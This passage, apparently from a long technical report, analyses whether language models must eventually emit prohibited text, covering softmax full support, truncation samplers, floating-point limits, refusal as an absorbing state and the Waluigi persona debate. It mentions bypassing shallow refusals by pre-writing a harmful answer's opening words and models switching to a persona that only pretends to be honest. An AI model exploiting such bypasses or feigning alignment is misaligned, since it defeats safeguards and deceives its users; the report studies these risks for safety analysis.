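The paper lists several limitations. The proof depends on softmax giving strictly positive probabilities, so it does not cover models that replace softmax with a function that can return exact zeros. The analysis covers only models that write one token after another, and it does not address whether a computer could calculate the probabilities involved. The result also concerns the model's own probabilities. A program that always picks the most probable token may never stop, even when the model is tight. Du and colleagues give the example of a two-letter model that starts with "a" and then assigns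 a probability of 0.7 to another "a" at each step, so the program writes "a" forever.

Step 1 also requires the model's inputs to be bounded. If the model marked positions by adding the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the vectors, the inputs would be unbounded and this proof would not apply. Methods that use position only to adjust the attention weights do not cause this problem, because the weights still add up to one.

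### The semiotic physics dispute

A disagreement on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, depended on this question. In January 2023 Jan K published a post there on "semiotic physics", an attempt to study the text a language model writes as physicists study a system that changes over time. Proposition 1 of the post was the claim that the probability of a particular sequence of tokens falls towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

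Each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below one, but an infinite product of such numbers can be positive, as the example with hazard 1/(t + 1)² shows, so the proposition is not obvious. It also matters for whether a prohibited output is certain. Suppose a model writes only 0s and 1s, and "1" is the prohibited text. The model avoids it forever only by writing 0 every time. If the probability of a row of 0s does not fall to zero as the row gets longer, the model has a positive chance of never writing a 1.

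Several readers objected to the proposition. One pointed out that a model could write 0 with probability one every time. Another replied that softmax never gives a probability of exactly one, but that the proposition still fails if the context is unlimited. Suppose that after n zeros in a row, with n at least 2, the probability of writing a 1 is 1/n^1.001. This probability is always positive, but its sum over all n is finite, so the row of zeros may never end.

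The exponent of 1.001 is only just large enough to make the sum finite. The sum is about 1,000, and with an exponent of 1 it would be infinite. A model that follows this rule and has already written two zeros has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴ of writing zeros forever. That probability is tiny, but it is enough to refute the proposition. With an exponent of 2, the probability would be one half.

Probability theorists know this structure as a renewal process. Gallesco, Gallo and Takahashi (2025), in *Uniqueness of Stationary Compatible Probability Measures for Chains of Infinite Order*, discuss a version in which the probability of writing a 1 depends only on how many 0s the process has written since the last 1. If that probability is q₀ after no zeros, q₁ after one and so on, a run of zeros that follows a 1 lasts for ever with probability (1 − q₀)(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

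Their analysis also describes the long run when the expected wait is infinite. Suppose the probability of a 1 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on as a run of zeros lengthens, and is zero after an endless past of zeros. Every run of zeros then almost surely ends, so the process writes infinitely many 1s. But the average gap between them is infinite, and the only stationary distribution is the one in which every symbol is 0. The share of 1s in the text therefore shrinks towards zero, which shows that a prohibited output can be certain to recur while becoming ever rarer.

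Jan K accepted the criticism and revised the post in February. The new version of the proposition applies only to models that are "non-degenerate", meaning that, for some fixed ε above zero, no token has a probability above 1 − ε in almost any context. Each additional token then multiplies the probability of the sequence by at most 1 − ε, with finitely many exceptions, so the product goes to zero. In this report's terms, ε is a uniform lower bound on the hazard of leaving any particular sequence.

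The post includes an experiment that bears on whether real models meet this condition. Jan K used ada, an OpenAI language model, to generate sequences of coin flips, with the probability of every token except 0 and 1 set to zero. The model ended its sequences with 0 much more often than with 1. After writing the same token four or five times in a row, it kept predicting that token with a probability close to one. Any particular sequence of 20 fair coin flips has a probability of about one in a million, but 20 zeros in a row have a probability of 82% if each zero has a probability of 0.99.

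The revised post concedes that a real model might be degenerate if it falls into a very strong repeating loop. The transformer result implies that this concession was unnecessary for transformers sampled directly from softmax. If every token has a probability of at least η in every context, no token's probability can exceed 1 − η, so the model is non-degenerate however long its context. The counterexample requires a score gap that grows without limit, roughly like the logarithm of the number of zeros, but a transformer's score gaps are bounded. The counterexample therefore disproves the original proposition for next-token rules in general, but no fixed transformer can follow its rule forever.

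A transformer could still follow the rule in the counterexample for a very long time. If the scores of 0 and 1 can differ by up to 40, the model can match the rule for about 2 × 10¹⁷ zeros before it reaches that limit. At 100 tokens per second, this would take about 70 million years. The hazard would keep falling throughout any experiment of practical length, and only the proof shows that it must level off.

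### How much the guarantee is worth

Compactness shows that a smallest probability exists, but not how large it is. To calculate a lower bound, we need to bound the gap between scores. For example, if no token's score is ever more than 40 below the highest, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the temperature is 1, then by the floor formula each token has a probability of at least exp(−40)/100,000, or about 4 × 10⁻²³.

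A service that generated a trillion tokens a day would take about 64 million years on average to produce a single token whose probability stayed at this floor. For a string of ten tokens, the guaranteed probability is the tenth power of the floor, about 10⁻²²⁴. Raising the assumed gap from 40 to 50 lowers the guaranteed probability of each token by a factor of about 22,000. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap from 40 to 80, and lowers the floor to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰.

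As in the previous section, the guaranteed value assumes the worst case at every token. If only the first of the ten tokens is at the floor and each of the other nine has a probability of 0.5 given the tokens before it, the string has a probability of about 10⁻²⁵, nearly 200 orders of magnitude above the guaranteed value.

### A series of improving models

The transformer result applies to a single model with fixed weights. Developers replace their models, often within a year, and try to make each one safer than the last. Each model may have its own positive lower bound, but these bounds can shrink toward zero over the series, leaving no positive bound that holds for every model. Any one of the models would almost surely produce a prohibited output if it ran forever, but each runs for only a finite time.

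The divergence criterion still applies. Let a year's total hazard, H, be the sum of the hazards of all its responses. When the individual hazards are tiny, the probability of a year without a prohibited output is very close to exp(−H).

Suppose the total hazard is 0.1 in the first year, which means a 9.5% chance of a prohibited output that year, and that it halves every year after that. The total over all years is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2. The probability that a prohibited output ever appears is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. There is therefore about an 82% chance that one never appears, even though the risk is positive in every year.

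A slower improvement gives a different result:

| Total hazard in year n | Probability within 10 years | Probability within 100 years | Probability ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, halved every year | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 0.1/n | 25% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.1 every year | 63% | 99.995% | 100% |

If the hazard in year n is 0.1/n, it falls to a tenth of its original value by the tenth year and to a hundredth by the hundredth. A prohibited output is still certain eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. But the probability takes about 575 years to reach one half, so this certainty gives very little information about any period that people plan for.

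The total hazard in a year is the number of responses multiplied by the average risk per response, so it depends on use as well as on the model. If the hazard starts at 0.1 a year, and developers halve the risk per response every year while the number of responses doubles, the hazard stays at 0.1. A prohibited output is then still certain to occur eventually, with an average wait of about ten years.

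Old models can have the same effect. The calculation assumes that each model is retired when its successor arrives, but people can keep running a model whose weights are public. If they keep using the first year's model at any constant rate, its hazard alone sums to infinity, however safe the later models are.

The 18% also depends on the halving continuing forever. If the total hazard halved each year until it levelled off at 0.0001, it would match the halving series for the first ten years and differ only slightly in the eleventh. The probability of a prohibited output within a century would be about 19% instead of 18%, but one would eventually appear with probability one.

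## Whether every token really has a nonzero probability

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, which satisfies premise 1 of the argument, full support. But softmax is usually not the last step before sampling. After softmax, many programs set the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero, and finite precision can also round extremely small probabilities to zero.

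### Four rules for choosing a token

- **Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable token. Every other token has a probability of zero.
- **Top-k sampling** keeps the k most probable tokens and sets the rest to zero.
- **Nucleus sampling**, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced it.
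- **Min-p sampling** keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1.

The last three are forms of truncation sampling. After the cut, the program divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again. Suppose the context is "The soup needs more" and the vocabulary has six tokens:

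| Token | Softmax | Greedy | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 0.62 | 1 | 0.756 | 0.674 | 0.639 |
| pepper | 0.20 | 0 | 0.244 | 0.217 | 0.206 |
| time | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.109 | 0.103 |
| garlic | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.052 |
| love | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gravel | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens in every context, while the nucleus tends to range from one token to about a thousand, according to Holtzman and colleagues. Min-p limits the gap between a token's score and the highest score. With a fraction of 0.05 and a temperature of 1, it keeps a token only if the gap is at most 3.0, since exp(−3.0) is about 0.05. It would therefore remove the token from the first section that had a gap of 30 and a probability floor of 10⁻¹⁸.

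Engineers truncate because sampling from the full distribution can produce bad text. Holtzman and colleagues blame an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. If the tail had a total probability of 1% at each step, a text of 200 tokens would avoid it 13% of the time. One wrong token can also spoil what follows. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) illustrates this with older models that count word sequences. Their designers add a little probability to every word so that no text is impossible. When such a model samples a word that was possible only because of this addition, the resulting word sequence is one that never appeared in training, and the text turns into nonsense.

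Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a high enough cutoff removes every token that could not occur in real text. This condition is demanding, since a cutoff of 0.05 is high enough only if the model always gives every token at least 95% of its true probability. A cutoff also necessarily removes some tokens that do occur in real text. Because real text includes harmful text, a token that survives the cutoff may still belong to a prohibited output. Truncation rules were not designed to remove prohibited outputs, though they may do so.

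### Which rules apply by default

llama.cpp is a widely used open-source program for running language models on one's own computer. According to Debian's *llama-server* manual page, in a copy from August 2026, its server applies three of these rules one after another unless the user changes the settings. It keeps the 40 most probable tokens, then applies nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 and min-p with a fraction of 0.05, and only then applies a temperature of 0.8. At most 40 tokens in the whole vocabulary can therefore come next.

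Hugging Face's Transformers software library uses greedy decoding by default. If the user turns sampling on, it applies top-k with k = 50 and neither of the other two rules, according to Hugging Face's *Generation* documentation as of November 2025. A model's developer can override these defaults in a configuration file that comes with the model.

Premise 1 is therefore false for both programs by default, although a user can give every token a nonzero probability again by turning truncation off. Commercial services are harder to judge. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) reports a default temperature of 1.0 for both the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces, based on their documentation in July 2026. This does not show whether either service truncates, because a service can truncate at any temperature.

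Turning truncation off may do little harm. La Rosa compared sampling with and without it on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. On six models whose accuracy held up well as the temperature rose, no truncation rule improved on plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, apart from differences of at most 3.3 percentage points that could be chance. Other models lost much of their accuracy at 1.3, and truncation recovered most of it. So, at least on such tasks, an operator who stays at ordinary temperatures has no strong reason to use truncation, which gives some tokens zero probability.

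### Reachability in place of full support

Truncation makes premise 1 false, but the conclusion can survive if enough routes to a prohibited text remain. In a Markov chain with finitely many states, the exact condition is this:

From a given starting state, the chain reaches the prohibited set with probability one if and only if it can still reach that set from every state it can visit beforehand.

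"Reachable" means that some route has a positive probability. The proof has two halves.

1. **If the condition fails, the outcome is not certain.** The chain can then visit some state from which no route leads to the prohibited set. It has a positive probability of getting there first, and once there it never reaches the set.

2. **If the condition holds, the outcome is certain.** Every state the chain can visit has a route to the prohibited set. There are finitely many such states, so there is a number of steps N within which all of these routes arrive, and a smallest route probability δ above zero. Every block of N steps then succeeds with probability at least δ, and the block argument from the section on finite context windows gives probability one.

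A model with a finite context window still has finitely many states after truncation, because the four rules depend only on the probabilities, which depend only on the tokens in the window.

Du and colleagues give a small example in which the condition fails for the event of stopping. After the letter a, a model writes another a with probability 0.7, writes b with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After b it can only write b, so it can never stop. Since b is twice as likely as stopping, the model stops in only a third of all runs.

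*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) describes a property of ergodic processes that is stronger than the argument needs, namely that every word can be reached from every history. The argument requires only that the chain can always reach one prohibited text, even if it can no longer produce most words.

The two-letter chain from the section on finite context windows shows how truncation can make the condition fail. In that chain, the next letter is b with probability 0.01 after an a and 0.2 after a b, and the prohibited string "bb" almost surely appears.

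With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, the outcome depends on the last letter. After an a, the probability of another a reaches 0.9 on its own, so the sampler drops b and the model writes a forever. After a b, the probability of an a is only 0.8, so the sampler keeps both letters. The model then either writes another b, with probability 0.2, and completes "bb", or writes an a, after which "bb" can never appear. The probability of ever producing the prohibited string therefore falls from 1 to 0 if the last letter was a, and to 0.2 if it was b.

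Top-k with k = 2 changes nothing, because there are only two letters. With k = 1 it is the same as greedy decoding, so "bb" never appears from either start. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 has the same effect as the nucleus here, since b's probability of 0.01 is below 0.05 × 0.99. With a fraction of 0.01 the limit falls to 0.0099, so b is kept and "bb" is certain again.

Temperature never matters to full support, but it can matter a great deal to a truncated sampler. If the program applies the temperature first and the nucleus rule with p = 0.9 second, the probability that "bb" ever appears is:

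| Temperature | Starting from a | Starting from b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

For a model starting from "a", the prohibited output goes from impossible to certain at a temperature of about 2.09, where the probability of "a" following "a" falls below 0.9. By default, llama.cpp applies temperature last, after filtering the tokens, so changing the temperature does not change which tokens remain.

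The result can depend even on the exact wording of the rule. Suppose a had a probability of exactly 0.9 after every a. The definition in Holtzman and colleagues would drop b, because a alone reaches the threshold of 0.9. Welleck and colleagues require a total strictly above the threshold, so their definition would keep b. Starting from a, the string "bb" would be impossible under the first definition and certain to appear eventually under the second.

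### How much truncation rules out in a real model

A real model has far too many states for anyone to check the condition. It is easy to check one text after one prompt, by running the model on the text and seeing whether each token survives the cut. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, did this with human writing. They took fiction, news and Wikipedia articles, ran five open models on them, and counted the tokens that a truncated sampler could not have produced at that point:

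| Rule | Human tokens ruled out |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8.0% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 3.9% |

The human's choice was typically the model's first or second, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because a few choices ranked very low. In a separate analysis with GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the tokens ruled out were disproportionately content words. Rules that keep every token whose probability is above a small fixed threshold did better, but the best of them still ruled out 4 to 5%.

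If a sampler rules out 8% of the tokens in human text, independently of one another, the chance that it rules out none is 19% for a text of 20 tokens and 0.02% for one of 100. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that the exclusions may depend on one another, so these figures are rough. They still suggest that a truncated sampler cannot produce most long texts after a given prompt.

Truncation matters most when the prohibited set is a single exact text. If it contains every working recipe for some poison, truncation has to block every phrasing, and phrasings that use high-probability words are the hardest to block. Truncation also depends on the context, so a sentence that top-k sampling rules out after a question about gardening may easily remain possible after a request to repeat it word for word.

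Truncation raises the guaranteed minimum probability of the texts that survive it. Under llama.cpp's defaults, each surviving token has a probability of at least about 1 in 1,700, because at most 40 tokens survive and, after the temperature step, each is at least 0.024 times as probable as the top one (0.05 to the power 1/0.8). A surviving string of 20 tokens therefore has a probability of at least about 10⁻⁶⁵, whereas the bound worked out earlier for an untruncated Llama 3 8B was about 10⁻¹²¹⁴. Truncation makes some texts impossible and the others, if anything, more likely, because the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1 after each cut. If the nucleus has a total probability of 0.9 at each of 20 steps, this rescaling makes a surviving 20-token text about eight times as probable.

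### Models that cannot stop

Truncation can also remove the end-of-sequence token. If that token always ranks below the cutoff, the response never ends. Welleck and colleagues proved in 2020 that this can happen even when the model almost surely stops under plain sampling. They constructed a network that gives every ordinary token a positive score and the end-of-sequence token a negative one. Because the scores are bounded, plain sampling almost surely ends every text. But the end-of-sequence token always ranks last, so a sampler that truncates at least one token at each step always removes it, and the text never ends.

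They then looked for the effect in trained models. They gave two kinds of recurrent network the first ten tokens of Wikipedia sentences and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training text. None did with plain sampling, but with greedy decoding about 12% did in one kind of network and 1.5% in the other. The smallest version of GPT-2, further trained on Wikipedia, failed to finish within 500 tokens in 38% of cases under greedy decoding.

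The evidence for nucleus sampling is weaker. At p = 0.2, a much stricter setting than usual, only 0.06% and 0.13% of continuations from the two networks reached the length limit. When Welleck and colleagues changed the sampler so that it always kept the end-of-sequence token, the rates fell to 0.04% and 0.01%, and they attribute these remaining cases to the finite limit. The non-termination rate also approached zero as they relaxed the cutoff. The theorem shows that a truncated model can run forever, but the experiments give little reason to expect it at p = 0.95.

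Truncation makes premise 1 false, but it can help make premise 4, that the process never stops, true. Even a response that never ends need not become harmful, because it may be stuck in a loop that contains nothing prohibited.

Nucleus sampling can make such loops permanent. Holtzman and colleagues found that a phrase becomes more probable each time the model repeats it. If every token has a nonzero probability and the context window is finite, the model almost surely leaves every loop eventually. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, the model cannot leave a loop if the token that continues it always has a probability of at least 0.95, because the sampler removes every other token. The loop in Jan K's coin-flip experiment would therefore be permanent under this rule if the repeated token kept a probability above 0.95 once it filled the window.

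A test that takes little compute can help show that a prohibited output is not certain. The test fills the window with a single repeated token, runs the model once and checks whether any other token survives truncation. If none does, the window stays the same forever. If the model can reach that state from its prompt without first producing a prohibited output, it has a positive probability of never producing one. llama.cpp offers a penalty on repeated tokens that could end this repetition, but the penalty is off by default.

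### The limits of the computer

Even if an operator switches off all truncation, the program still calculates exp(x) with a finite number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, the smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ or e⁻¹⁰³, and the computer rounds anything below half of that to zero.

Programs usually subtract the highest score from all the others before they apply softmax, so a token's exponential becomes exactly zero when its score gap, divided by the temperature, is more than about 104. Some processors also treat the smallest numbers in the format as zero, which lowers the limit to about 87. In the breakfast example from the first section, "petrol" had a score 10 below "tea", so it becomes impossible at temperatures below about 0.096.

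This refutes premise 1 taken literally, because the probability is exactly zero. But it affects only tokens whose probability was already below about 10⁻⁴⁵. At that probability, a service that generated a trillion tokens a day would take about 10³³ days to produce one.

The limited precision of the random number is a more serious problem. In one common method, the program lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number and picks the token whose segment contains it. A 24-bit random number can take only about 16.8 million values, spaced about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. A segment shorter than that may contain none of these values, in which case the program never picks the token in that context. If the segment contains one, the program picks the token with probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is higher than the probability the model assigned. If the position of its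 segment varied at random, a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would be possible in roughly one context in 60.

If the program sorts the tokens from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, a token with probability 10⁻⁹ has no chance of being selected. The rare tokens come last, where the running total is close to 1 and the format can represent only numbers about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Adding 10⁻⁹ leaves the total unchanged, so the range of random numbers that would select the token has no length.

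A program can instead draw a separate random number u for each token, divide the token's probability by −ln u, and pick the token with the largest result. With 24-bit numbers strictly between 0 and 1, this method can't pick a token that is less than about 4 × 10⁻⁹ times as probable as the top one. Many programs use 53-bit random numbers, which reduce the spacing in the first method to about 10⁻¹⁶.

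A sampler with such a limit in effect truncates unintentionally, with a very low cutoff. The uniform lower bounds in the earlier sections, such as 4 × 10⁻²³ for a token with a score gap of 40, are far below the smallest probability these methods can sample, so a proof that relies on those bounds does not apply to such a sampler. The conclusion may still hold, because the reachability condition requires only some route through more probable tokens, and a cutoff near 10⁻⁸ blocks far fewer routes than one of 0.05.

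The last limit is that most programs choose tokens with a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns an internal state into a number that looks random and then updates the state. Once the program has set the starting state, called the seed, each token is determined by what came before, so strictly speaking the next token has a probability of one and all the others have a probability of zero. The text window and the generator together also have finitely many states, so an endless run without outside input must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself exactly. If no prohibited output has appeared by the time the first repetition is complete, none ever will.

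For long runs, this mostly limits the idealisation and barely weakens the argument. The Mersenne Twister, Python's standard generator, repeats only after about 4 × 10⁶⁰⁰¹ numbers. GPT-3 has 10⁹⁶²⁸ states, so the model and generator together have about 10¹⁵⁶³⁰. Over any period that matters, someone who does not know the seed can treat the tokens as random draws. An operator can also keep adding physical randomness, such as electrical noise, and then the run need not repeat.

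A small seed can make a short response impossible even when the model gives it a nonzero probability. If a program sets a new 32-bit seed for each response and everything else stays the same, a given prompt has at most about 4.3 billion possible responses. If a prohibited response has a probability of 10⁻¹² under the model, the expected number of seeds that produce it is about 0.004, so there is a 99.6% chance that no seed does. In that case the program will never give that response to that prompt, however often people ask.

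## Responses that end, refusals, and states that cannot be left

Premise 4, that the process never stops, is false for an ordinary chatbot answer, which either becomes prohibited at some token or ends without doing so. Both outcomes are absorbing, meaning the chain cannot leave them. Nazeri and colleagues fill every position after the end-of-sequence token with an empty symbol, so a response that has ended harmlessly can never become harmful. The chain almost surely reaches one of the two outcomes, but the probability that it reaches the prohibited one is below one.

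### A race between two outcomes

Suppose that at each token the response becomes prohibited with probability h, ends with probability e, and otherwise continues. (Here e is the stopping rate, not the number 2.718.) Let p be the per-response risk, the probability that the response becomes prohibited before it ends. Either this happens at the first token, with probability h, or the response continues, with probability 1 − h − e, and is then in the same position as at the start. So

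p = h + (1 − h − e)p, which gives p = h/(h + e)

With h = 10⁻⁹ and e = 1/500, a response averages about 500 tokens and p is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million. With the same h, a model that never stopped would eventually produce a prohibited output with probability one. Longer runs carry more risk. An agent whose runs average a million tokens has e = 10⁻⁶ and a risk of about 0.1% per run.

In a real model both rates change with the text. Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the general formula in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*. They multiply the fundamental matrix, which contains the expected number of visits to each state, by the probability of stepping from each state into a harmful one. The constant-rate example has only one state, with 1/(h + e) expected visits, so multiplying by h gives h/(h + e), as before.

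### Many responses

Over a whole deployment, if N responses are independent and each has risk p, the probability of at least one prohibited response is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This tends to one as N grows, for any positive p. With p = 5 × 10⁻⁷:

| Responses | Probability of at least one prohibited response |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 39% |
| 1,400,000 | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.3% |

The end-of-sequence token does not change the expected number of tokens before the first prohibited output in this example. The expected wait is two million responses of 500 tokens, or a billion tokens, the same as for a single endless response with h = 10⁻⁹. This equality depends on h being constant. If most of the risk lies in the first few tokens, where the model either refuses or complies, a million short responses are riskier than one long response with the same number of tokens. If the risk rises as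 the text gets longer, ending responses often reduces it.

Sending the same prompt repeatedly, with fresh random draws and nothing carried over, satisfies the formula's assumptions. If the prompts differ, (1 − p)ᴺ becomes a product of factors (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the i-th prompt produces a prohibited output. If these probabilities sum to infinity, the model eventually produces a prohibited output with probability one.

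### Two meanings of "absorbing"

A prohibited output is absorbing only by definition: the process counts as absorbed once one appears, whatever the model writes next.

People also call a mode of behaviour, such as refusal or hostility, absorbing when they mean that the model can never leave it. Full support rules this out in the strict sense. With a finite context window, the model can get from any full window to any other with positive probability, so it can leave every mode that does not include all full windows. Truncation can create modes with no exit, as with the loops in the previous section.

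*Topological constraints on self-organisation in locally interacting systems* (Sacco, Sakthivadivel and Levin, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with an argument from physics. The paper assigns higher energy to less probable tokens. Switching from one pattern of text to another raises the energy by at most the window length times the highest energy of any token. But a longer text has more places where the switch could occur, and the entropy gained grows with the logarithm of the number of places. At any temperature above zero, the entropy eventually outweighs the energy increase, so the model cannot settle permanently into a single pattern.

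"Eventually" can again mean a very long time. If the maximum cost is 20 and the temperature is 1, the argument requires a text of about exp(20), or 485 million, tokens. If each token in a window of 2,048 could cost 20, it requires about 10¹⁷⁷⁸⁹ tokens. A mode of behaviour can therefore outlast any real run without being absorbing.

### Refusal as an absorbing state

Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, a known weakness that Kao and colleagues analyze with Markov chains. *Any-Depth Alignment* describes how models therefore refuse harmful requests reliably at the start of their turn but lose this protection once a harmful answer is under way, for instance because an attacker has written its opening words. One remedy is to train the model on examples in which a refusal comes later in the response. Kao and colleagues call the position of that refusal the safety depth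 and ask how deep it should be.

Kao and colleagues define a model as safely aligned if its probability of ever reaching harmful text is at most a small ε from every starting state that is not already harmful. Under full support, an endless run could not meet this definition, because the probability would be one. They avoid this by assuming that refusal is absorbing, meaning that after a sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that", the model either stops or stays in a refusal state forever.

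Their main theorem describes how training could bring a model close to this ideal. They represent the model as a table of transition probabilities and assume that each fine-tuning step adds a bias that raises the probability of staying in refusal and lowers the probability of leaving. The biases shrink by a constant factor with each step. A refusal state is "δ-absorbing" if the probability of staying in it is within δ of one and the probability of moving to any other given state is at most δ. According to the theorem, every refusal state becomes δ-absorbing if the learning rate is high enough and training lasts long enough.

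The same condition determines the safety depth. One example has two refusal states, at depths 1 and 2, which need learning rates above 0.06 and 0.08 respectively. At a rate of 0.075 the theorem covers only depth 1, and at 0.09 it covers both.

The theorem does not match its proof. Its formula for the table after t steps includes only the latest bias, which fades away, while the proof adds up all the biases. In the paper's first example, the probability of staying in refusal starts at 0.7 and δ is 0.01, and the theorem requires 65 steps. The theorem's formula gives a probability of 0.7001 after those steps. If one adds up the biases, as the example does, the value exceeds 1, the maximum for a probability, at the sixth step and reaches about 1.43 at the 65th. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that the entries can leave the permitted range, and they normalise the table in their numerical experiments.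 The remaining claim, that repeated pushes towards refusal make refusal sticky, is plausible but modest. The paper assumes, but does not show, that fine-tuning a real model amounts to such pushes.

The experiments are of two kinds. In a simulated chain with four states, the probability of leaving the refusal state fell from about 0.75 to below 0.01 over 50 steps. This run used biases that did not shrink, a case that the theorem excludes. Kao and colleagues also fine-tuned three small language models on 100 harmful instructions and tested them on 330 others, with a fourth small model as the judge. For Google's Gemma 2B, the average safety scores were:

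| Training | Safety score |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.35 |
| Refusal at the start only | 0.42 |
| Refusal at a random depth | 0.46 |
| Phrases rotated, so that the refusal's position varies | 0.61 |

A later version of the paper, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, reports that rotation improved the scores of six models. This is useful evidence for the training method but little evidence about whether refusal is absorbing, because the score rates answers to harmful requests and does not measure how often a model complies after refusing. Kao and colleagues list the small models and datasets as a limitation.

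They also combined several models. If five models each have a risk of at most 2%, the chance that at least one of them fails is at most 10%. If the combined system fails only when a majority of the models fail, the risk is much lower but still above zero. It is about 0.008% if the failures are independent, although models trained on the same data probably tend to fail together.

### When refusal is only nearly absorbing

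A small example shows what happens to the guarantee if the model can leave refusal. Suppose that a model in its ordinary state refuses at the next step with probability 0.999 and produces a prohibited output with probability 0.001. From refusal it returns to the ordinary state with probability δ at each step, and the process has no end:

| δ | Prohibited within 1,000 steps | Prohibited ever | Expected wait |
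|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | infinite |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 100% | about 1 billion steps |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 100% | about 100,000 steps |

The probability of ever producing a prohibited output is 0.1% when δ is zero and 100% when δ is positive, however small. The probability of producing one within 1,000 steps hardly changes when δ goes from zero to one in a million. A guarantee of near-absorption can therefore be very useful for a bounded run, though it is no help for an endless one.

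How long the model stays in refusal depends on δ and on what counts as a step. If a step is one token and δ is 0.01, the value in Kao and colleagues' examples, the model stays in refusal for 100 tokens on average and has a 0.7% chance of staying there for 500.

An ordinary chatbot is protected mostly because its response ends soon after the refusal. If, at each token after the refusal begins, the response ends with probability 0.05 and the model leaves refusal with probability δ, the chance that it leaves refusal before the response ends is δ/(δ + 0.05). This is 17% for δ = 0.01 and about 0.002% for δ = 10⁻⁶. Even if the model leaves refusal, it may write something harmless.

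### Personas that take over

In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Cleo Nardo (2023) argued that bad behaviour, rather than refusal, is absorbing. The essay starts from the idea that a language model continues a text as some character would. A prompt that describes a polite, honest assistant fits a character who really is polite and honest, whom Nardo calls a luigi. It also fits one who is only pretending, a waluigi, named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. A hostile line rules out the luigi, but a polite line is consistent with both. Nardo therefore conjectured that the model must eventually switch to the waluigi and never switch back.

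As evidence, Nardo cited published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and never turned polite again. This support is weak because people share the conversations that go wrong. One reader, who had never seen such a switch, suspected that the examples were cherry-picked.

Another reader objected that a chance of collapse at every step does not make collapse certain, and a third gave a numerical example. Suppose the sincere character always writes A, the pretender writes A or B with equal probability, and the model initially considers them equally likely. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the sincere character, so the hazard of the first B is 1/4, then 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. These hazards have a finite sum, and the probability that a B ever appears is one half. The earlier example of the operator who tosses a coin to decide whether to install a filter has the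 same structure.

The reply was that a finite context window limits how much evidence the model can accumulate. With a window of ten tokens, the context never contains more than ten As, so the model's probability for the pretender never falls below 1/1,025 and the hazard never falls below 1/2,050. The model then eventually writes a B with probability one, after at most 2,050 tokens on average. If the pretender writes only B after the first one, the model never returns to A. This restores Nardo's conclusion, but a longer window makes the wait far longer, and with GPT-3's 2,048-token window it would be about 10⁶¹⁷ tokens.

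Cleo Nardo (2023) then restated the claim in terms of Markov chains in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*. Nardo defines a state as absorbing if the probability of staying in it at each step is approximately one, and claims in a lemma that the probability of staying for n steps is then approximately one for every n. The lemma is false. If the probability of staying is 0.999 per step, the chance of staying for 1,000 steps is 37%, and for 10,000 steps it is 0.005%.

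The post also contains a toy model in which an unfriendly token makes every later token unfriendly. Tomek Korbak objected in the comments that softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so no state is strictly absorbing and a waluigi can always switch back to a luigi. Nardo answered that the states would be exactly absorbing at a temperature of zero, which is greedy decoding. Both are right, because they describe different samplers. If every token can be sampled, the model can always leave the bad persona, but greedy decoding can trap it in either the bad persona or the good one.

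A third commenter pointed out that a program does not have to delete the oldest token when the window is full. If it always keeps the opening instruction and deletes the text after it, the instruction continues to make the good persona more likely. Under full support, this makes a switch less likely but still possible.

In the discussion of the first essay, Nardo eventually gave up the claim that the switch is inevitable, because the model could instead get stuck repeating one word, which is also "approximately-absorbing". Under full support, Nardo did not need to give up the claim, because the model almost surely leaves the repetition too and eventually writes a hostile line. The repetition can still change how much of its time the model spends writing hostile text.

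### First entry and long-run share

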